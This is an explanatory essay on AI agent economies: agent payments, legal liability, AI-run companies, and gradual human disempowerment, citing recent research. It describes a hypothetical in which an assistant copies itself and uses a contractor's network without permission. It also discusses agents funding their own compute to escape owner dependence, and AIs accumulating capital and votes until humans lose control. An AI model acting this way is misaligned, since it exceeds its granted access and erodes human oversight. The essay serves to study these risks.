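The agents in these markets mostly spend money that developers put in their wallets. They buy computing power, web data or help from a more capable model without asking anyone to approve each purchase. Grigera Naón reports that around 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. That suggests the wallets are used regularly, but also that the agents depend on their owners for more money.

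An agent trading for itself would have to keep its income and decide how to use it. None of these studies identifies an agent that does so. In the linked groups that Ling and colleagues traced, money tended to return to the operators who had supplied it. However, an independent agent could easily go undetected in blockchain records, because they show which wallet holds the money but not who controls the wallet.

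An AI agent could hold the key to a wallet that no person could open. It would control the money but not legally own it, so it could not sue a thief. Whoever ran its computer could also switch it off. *The Agent Economy* proposes making such agents more independent by letting them rent chips and buy electricity through blockchain markets. An agent that earned $100 a day and needed $60 for computing could then keep itself running and use the other $40 to expand. It would no longer depend on one owner, but people would still own the chips and power stations, and a rise in the price of electricity could shut it down.

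### Who answers for an agent?

An AI agent cannot be sued or fined, so any liability for what it does falls on a person or a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

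That was an easy case because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. Hodge points out that no person approves the payment when an agent pays through x402, and that public registries rely on owners to identify themselves voluntarily. Even a known owner may escape liability. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law usually holds people responsible for an agent only when it acts within the authority they gave it or appeared to give it. The law also rarely punishes people for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who tells an AI to "go make $1 million" has authorised almost any action, but can foresee very little of what the AI will do.

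Hadfield and Koh see two ways to close this gap. The law could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for everything the agent does, or it could treat agents as legal persons, with their own assets that a court could seize. Both approaches need a reliable way to identify agents, much as ancient Athens required citizens to register in a village before they could own land or use the courts.

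Agent markets would also need records of past conduct. A permanent blacklist would discourage cheating, but it might exclude an agent for one accident and drive all the business to a few agents with long, clean records. Governments might license agents for work such as law or finance, and allow them to trade only on approved platforms. Governments could then use those platforms to control what passes between the AI and human economies.

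### Companies run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imaginary case to illustrate the problem of identifying AIs. A person accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies, and some of these AIs use a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

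Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court. An agent would act for the company by presenting a digital certificate, and a public registry could show the limits of the agent's authority, such as contracts worth up to $10,000. The company would be responsible for anything done with its certificate, even by a rogue agent. Its owners would have to identify themselves, but they would usually risk only the money they had invested, as shareholders do now.

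Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to avoid breaking the law because damages would use up money they need for their own goals. Goldstein and Salib had earlier proposed property rights for AIs, whereas an A-corp's profits ultimately belong to people. An owner could withdraw all the money and close the company. If the company was doing well, the owner might instead let the AIs use some of its assets for their own purposes, as a kind of salary.

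Critics could object that successful A-corps would leave AIs in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will make someone rich anyway, perhaps only the few companies that develop AI. A-corps would at least have visible assets that governments could tax and redistribute. Voters could also ban AIs from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they have a good record, or require developers to train AIs differently so that they don't all share the same goals.

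The reply depends on voters being able to impose these rules, so it is convincing if A-corps are small compared with the human economy but weaker if they pay most of the taxes and employ most of the lobbyists.

### Where the law rules out AI persons

At least three American states have passed laws forbidding legal personhood for AI, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover animals or parts of nature such as rivers, so they were not a response to agent markets alone. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Most other places have no specific ban, but their laws don't recognise an AI as a person either.

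The American bans would prevent an AI from owning property in its own name, but they probably wouldn't prevent an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person. Ordinary company law may be a bigger obstacle. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations whose members govern them through software. States generally recognise companies from other states, so an A-corp registered in a state that allows it could probably do business in many others. The legal status of AI-run companies, like permeability, is therefore hard for one government to control.

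### One economy or two?

For now, the human economy is absorbing AI agents. Owners fund their agents, mostly to do the owners' own tasks. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value were in USDC, a digital currency that its issuer, Circle, ties to the dollar. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have joined the foundation that oversees x402, and Amazon's cloud business lets agents pay with it, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. This matches the permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues predicted, although it is still far from vast.

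Payment data also leave out much of what agents do, because agents working for the same company don't need to pay each other. Hadfield and Koh think AI could make large organisations so much easier to run that a few companies operate across many industries. The agent economy would then grow inside companies that people own, and little of its activity would show up as trade.

The same infrastructure could later support a separate economy. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that rival companies were developing shared rules for communication between agents. Such rules make it easier for agents to serve human customers, but also to trade with each other without a human customer. The clearest sign of separation would be agents that earned most of their income from other agents and spent it on other agents, without an owner taking the profit.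 Counting payments can't establish this, since one operator with a few thousand wallets can produce the same pattern.

If a separate agent economy formed, people and agents could still profit from trading across the boundary, so a ban would work only if the expected penalty exceeded the gain. If an agent can make $20 by illegally exchanging $100 worth of agent credits for dollars, and inspectors catch one exchange in 50, the fine has to be about $1,000 to make the exchange unprofitable. The agent could also split the exchange into a thousand payments of 10 cents each. Hodge warns that controls designed for human payments miss such transfers because each one is too small to attract attention.

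Governments could instead regulate the few companies that agents' payments pass through. Ling and colleagues identified only 30 facilitators on Base, one of which dominated the market. Circle can freeze USDC in a particular wallet. Regulating these companies could therefore greatly limit agents' access to dollars, although agents might then switch to other currencies.

The Tokugawa shoguns controlled trade at Nagasaki and profited from it. A government that charged a fee on every exchange between agent credits and dollars would likewise have a reason to keep the two economies separate. But if the fee was too high, agents would evade it or move their business to a country that charged less. The main financial centres would have to agree on similar rules, preferably before many companies depended on unrestricted trade with agents and could lobby against the rules.

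## Gradual disempowerment: how separation could fail without any theft

A separate human economy could fail even if no AI broke a law or seized any land. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and each system does what its user asks.

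### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate control and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

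In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Companies therefore have to make things people want, and have to pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology dies out if it destroys the communities that believe in it.

AI could remove this dependence through ordinary competition, even if nobody wants that to happen. If one company waits a day for a manager to check each decision and its rival lets AI decide at once, the first company will lose business until it does the same. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace.

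Kulveit and colleagues expect that once institutions no longer need people, they will drift away from what people want. AI could also help institutions act more effectively on bad incentives they already have. A company that profits from compulsive gambling, for example, could use AI to find each customer's weaknesses.

Voters may not be able to use the state to correct the economy, because each institution can also weaken the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes for decades. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose a government collects 80 units of tax from people and 20 from companies. After automation, it collects 5 from people and 195 from AI companies, and pays people 100 to live on. A tax strike by the people would once have cost the government 80 per cent of its revenue, but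 would now cost it 2.5 per cent, and the government could threaten to stop their payments.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. Officials come to see public debate as slow and delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making those decisions and become worse at challenging the AI's choices, which makes further delegation look more reasonable. Citizens can still vote, but their votes influence fewer and fewer decisions.

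Kulveit and colleagues cite oil-rich governments to support their view of the state, though the evidence on oil is more mixed than they suggest. Their claim about incentives is convincing, but it is uncertain how quickly institutions would respond to those incentives.

### One government or two?

Separation would create the conditions for this drift, because an AI economy that trades mostly with itself doesn't need human workers or customers. If one government taxed both economies, humans would provide a shrinking share of its revenue. In the earlier growth example, humans produce about 0.05 per cent of all output after 50 years.

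A human community with its own government would avoid that problem, because its officials would still depend on human taxes and its police would still be human. But the government would be tiny compared with the economy next door, and would have little say over the air, rivers and power lines they shared. Kulveit and colleagues raise a version of this problem for countries. If some countries limit AI to keep their institutions responsive, the most powerful economies might be in the countries where people have the least influence.

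### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, as in the earlier growth example, people control a falling share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Three economic routes could lead to the second outcome. AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as in Korinek's model. Businesses could stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Or markets could become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate.

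The supply-chain problem can arise without any shortage. Suppose a factory that makes tractor parts has fixed costs of $10 million and earns $1,000 per customer each year, so it needs 10,000 customers to stay open. If half of its 16,000 customers give up farming, it will close, and the other 8,000 will have to find parts elsewhere. A large human economy that had always made its own equipment could avoid this, but a community that had bought its parts from AI-run companies for decades would be much more exposed.

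Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. People who are rich but have little influence may live well as long as AIs have no use for the resources people need. If that changes, people will need a law to protect them, and by then they may no longer be able to get one passed.

### A farm that nobody steals

A family might own a 60-acre farm that earns $60,000 a year. If the land is worth $10,000 an acre and the county taxes it at 1 per cent of its value each year, the family owes $6,000. If data-centre companies then bid the price up to $200,000 an acre, the tax rises to $120,000, twice what the farm earns.

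The family can sell for $12 million, so it isn't poor. But if all its neighbours sell too, the human economy loses the land it needs to feed itself. Voters can prevent this by limiting property taxes. Since 1978, California has limited increases in a property's taxable value to 2 per cent a year, unless the property changes hands or the owner builds on it. Many places also tax farmland on what it earns as a farm. But a legislature can repeal such rules as easily as it passed them, and AI companies would have good reason to lobby for repeal.

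Zoning and food-safety rules could have a similar effect. A county might approve power stations on every side of the farm and forbid new houses nearby for safety reasons, so the children could inherit the land but not build homes on it. A food-safety law might require constant readings from sensors that only automated farms can afford. Each rule could have a sensible justification, and the family would still own the land.

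Suppose the family sells and buys an annuity of $40,000 a year, linked to average prices across the whole economy. It spends half of the money on food and housing, which then become five times as expensive, while everything else becomes 90 per cent cheaper. If AIs do most of the buying, food and housing might make up only 5 per cent of total spending. Average prices would then fall by about 65 per cent, and the annuity would fall with them to $13,800, while the same food and housing would cost the family $100,000 a year. The insurer would have kept its promise, but the annuity would have been linked to a price index that mostly reflected what AIs buy.

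The family might also invest badly. It could put its $12 million into established companies just before new AI-run firms replaced them, or an AI adviser working for a bank could persuade it to buy something it didn't understand.

Finally, the law could change who makes laws by giving AIs the vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons and become most of the world's producers and consumers. People become a minority of the electorate, and only some places still let them own machines more intelligent than themselves. This danger is unusual because AIs can be copied. If every copy could vote, a single AI whose copies doubled in number every week would outnumber eight billion people in 33 weeks.

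### Can people live on their capital?

The most common reply is that people will own the machines, so everyone could live on dividends even if wages disappeared. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines what would happen if human ownership survived. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) highlights its claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

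The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. Extra tools are of little use without more people to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. If robots can do the workers' part, accumulating capital would no longer have this effect, and capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise towards 100 per cent.

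Most people own too little for this to support them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient for income to 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

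A home is capital too, but an ordinary house doesn't help make robots or computers. Land might not help much either, at least at first. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time. They think it might approach 100 per cent once robot factories and solar panels fill the available space. A human community that owned only land could therefore collect modest rents for decades, and its land could become the most valuable thing in the economy just as AIs became strong enough to take it.

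A tax on capital could spread the income more widely, but investors can move their money. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's money as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on a tax, but a tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

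Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds that the right tax depends on whether a country owns its AI or imports it. An importing country loses part of its tax base, and ownership of its capital gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on residents can't reach it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreigners or autonomous AIs collect the profits, so the same problem applies to separate economies. If AI does what people want, Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income. Either policy would have to start before AIs owned most of the machines, because afterwards people could redistribute only what was left.

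### Would people remain the owners?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds them implausible. The assumptions require people to remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly in a world they barely understand, and keep their property rights even if they own a galaxy. If AIs can own property too, Zvi expects them to end up with nearly all the capital, because some of them will invest purely for growth.

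A difference in saving rates is enough to produce this result. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, people spend half of their returns, and AIs reinvest all of theirs. If AIs start with 1 per cent of all capital, they will own more than half of it after 53 years without cheating anyone.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had already argued that people would lose economic power even if they began by owning everything. New kinds of capital replace old ones, and investors can't buy a share of every new firm. Managers know much more about a business than its shareholders do, and investors can't capture all the value they finance. An investor might charge an AI agent 10 per cent for a loan because she doesn't know that its project will earn 40 per cent. The agent keeps the difference and needs to borrow less next time.

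How much this matters depends on how much of the returns goes to AIs instead of people. In the table, people start with all the capital, and total capital doubles 14 times, to about 16,000 times its original size. AIs receive and reinvest any returns that people fail to keep.

| Share of returns on their capital that people keep | Growth in people's wealth | People's final share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
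| 99% | 15,300 times | 93% |
| 90% | 8,000 times | 49% |
| 50% | 290 times | 2% |

Even in the last row, people become far richer on average than today, unless land and energy prices rise as much as incomes. Beren accepts that living standards may rise and expects the change to take decades or centuries. The argument is a strong account of relative disempowerment, but by itself it gives little reason to expect poverty.

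### Britain's landed aristocracy

Beren's historical example is the landowning class that dominated Europe before the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, this class lost most of its power peacefully, through elections, markets and taxes. In the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap American grain. Wheat prices roughly halved by the mid-1890s, and many landlords had to cut their rents.

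| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners as a share of British millionaires | 88% (1809–79) | 33% (1880–1914) |
| Aristocrats as a share of cabinet ministers, by one count | 60% (1867–84) | 27% (1917–24) |
| Farmland in England and Wales that owners farmed themselves | 11% (1914) | 36% (1927) |
| Top rate of tax on inherited estates | 8% (1894) | 40% (1919) |

The third row reflects huge land sales around the end of the First World War, when many tenants bought their farms. The last row shows how a change in law can shrink property without confiscating it. A family that paid 40 per cent tax at each of three deaths would keep about a fifth of its estate, unless the remainder grew between deaths. By 1949 the top rate was 80 per cent.

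British landowners kept their political power for a generation after their incomes began to fall. Aristocrats still made up more than half of cabinet ministers between 1885 and 1905. The House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could block any bill. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two elections later, Parliament took away the Lords' power to veto taxes.

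Electoral reform, as well as falling rents, weakened the landlords. Voters gained a secret ballot in 1872, and Parliament gave the vote to most male farm workers in 1884. Both changes would have weakened landlords even if wheat had stayed expensive. The example therefore supports the claim that groups who lose economic power seldom keep political power, but it can't show that the first loss caused the second.

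Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disagree about how badly the aristocrats did. One points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class can still live on rents. The families who are still famous are a misleading sample, since some owned coalfields or land under London, while families with only wheat fields had to sell.

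British landowners could also join the new elite by investing in railways, becoming company directors or marrying into industrial families. The people who replaced them ate the same food and lived under the same laws, and had no reason to want a world without the aristocrats' homes or farms. People who lost their power to AIs couldn't join the new elite in this way unless they could merge with machines, which Beren hopes will eventually be possible.

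### Would people notice and push back?

The critics' simplest point is that people still vote and write the laws. Arbel and colleagues rely on this in their case for AI-run companies. Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive the end of human labour. In their view, people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause enough destruction that others have to listen. Zvi, drawing on Kulveit, replies that people's share of the capacity for violence would also fall to zero. If so, protections should be written into law while armies still need human soldiers.

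Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Countries differ too, so Jedlička doubts that AI would spread in the same way through the United States, the European Union and China. Fear of advanced AI might cause serious conflict before the technology does.

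This is a good objection to any story in which people become irrelevant without protest, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The British army suppressed the machine-breakers, and the factories kept expanding. Strikes also rely on employers needing their workers, and AI would remove that need. Hollywood's writers could win concessions because studios still needed scripts from them.

Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want, might solve part of the problem. One commenter on Beren's essay imagines aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution with industrialists and workers completely devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would have kept most of their wealth because no manager would have taken advantage of them. Personal AI representatives could also read every planning proposal and warn the farming family before the county voted on it.

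*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that such representatives would help, but points out that companies and states pursue goals of their own. Its illustration assumes that people have 60 per cent of all agency today, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If AI representatives tripled people's agency while larger AI budgets multiplied that of companies and states by ten, people's share would fall to 31 per cent, even if every representative were perfectly loyal.

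The dispute is then about whether people could reverse the drift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that has let AI run its water supply for 20 years can still return to human operation if some engineers know how the pumps work and the council can legally end the contract. If the engineers have retired and every alternative supplier uses the same AI, the council's right to end the contract is of little use. A city could keep that option open by regularly practising running essential services without AI, but it would pay more for its water than its neighbours.

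The proposals from Kulveit and colleagues include human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. These face the same difficulty, because the more income people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues see such limits mainly as ways to gain time, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

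### How far has work moved to AI?

Current statistics show rapid adoption of AI but no collapse in human work. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that a growing number of companies use AI in the European Union and across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Labour-market projections suggest that people will change jobs and tasks, with more of them supervising AI, but that work won't disappear. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, but they rely on research from 2025 and expect much larger effects once companies reorganise.

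These figures don't measure influence very well, because a company that uses AI to draft a few emails and one that lets AI choose its investments can both count as users. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The closest available figures for unsupervised spending may be the totals for x402 payments, which are small and incomplete.

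Falling wages could be a late warning for the whole economy, as they are for single occupations in Restrepo's model. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Voters who demanded protection only once their pay fell would be doing so just as employers and governments stopped needing them.
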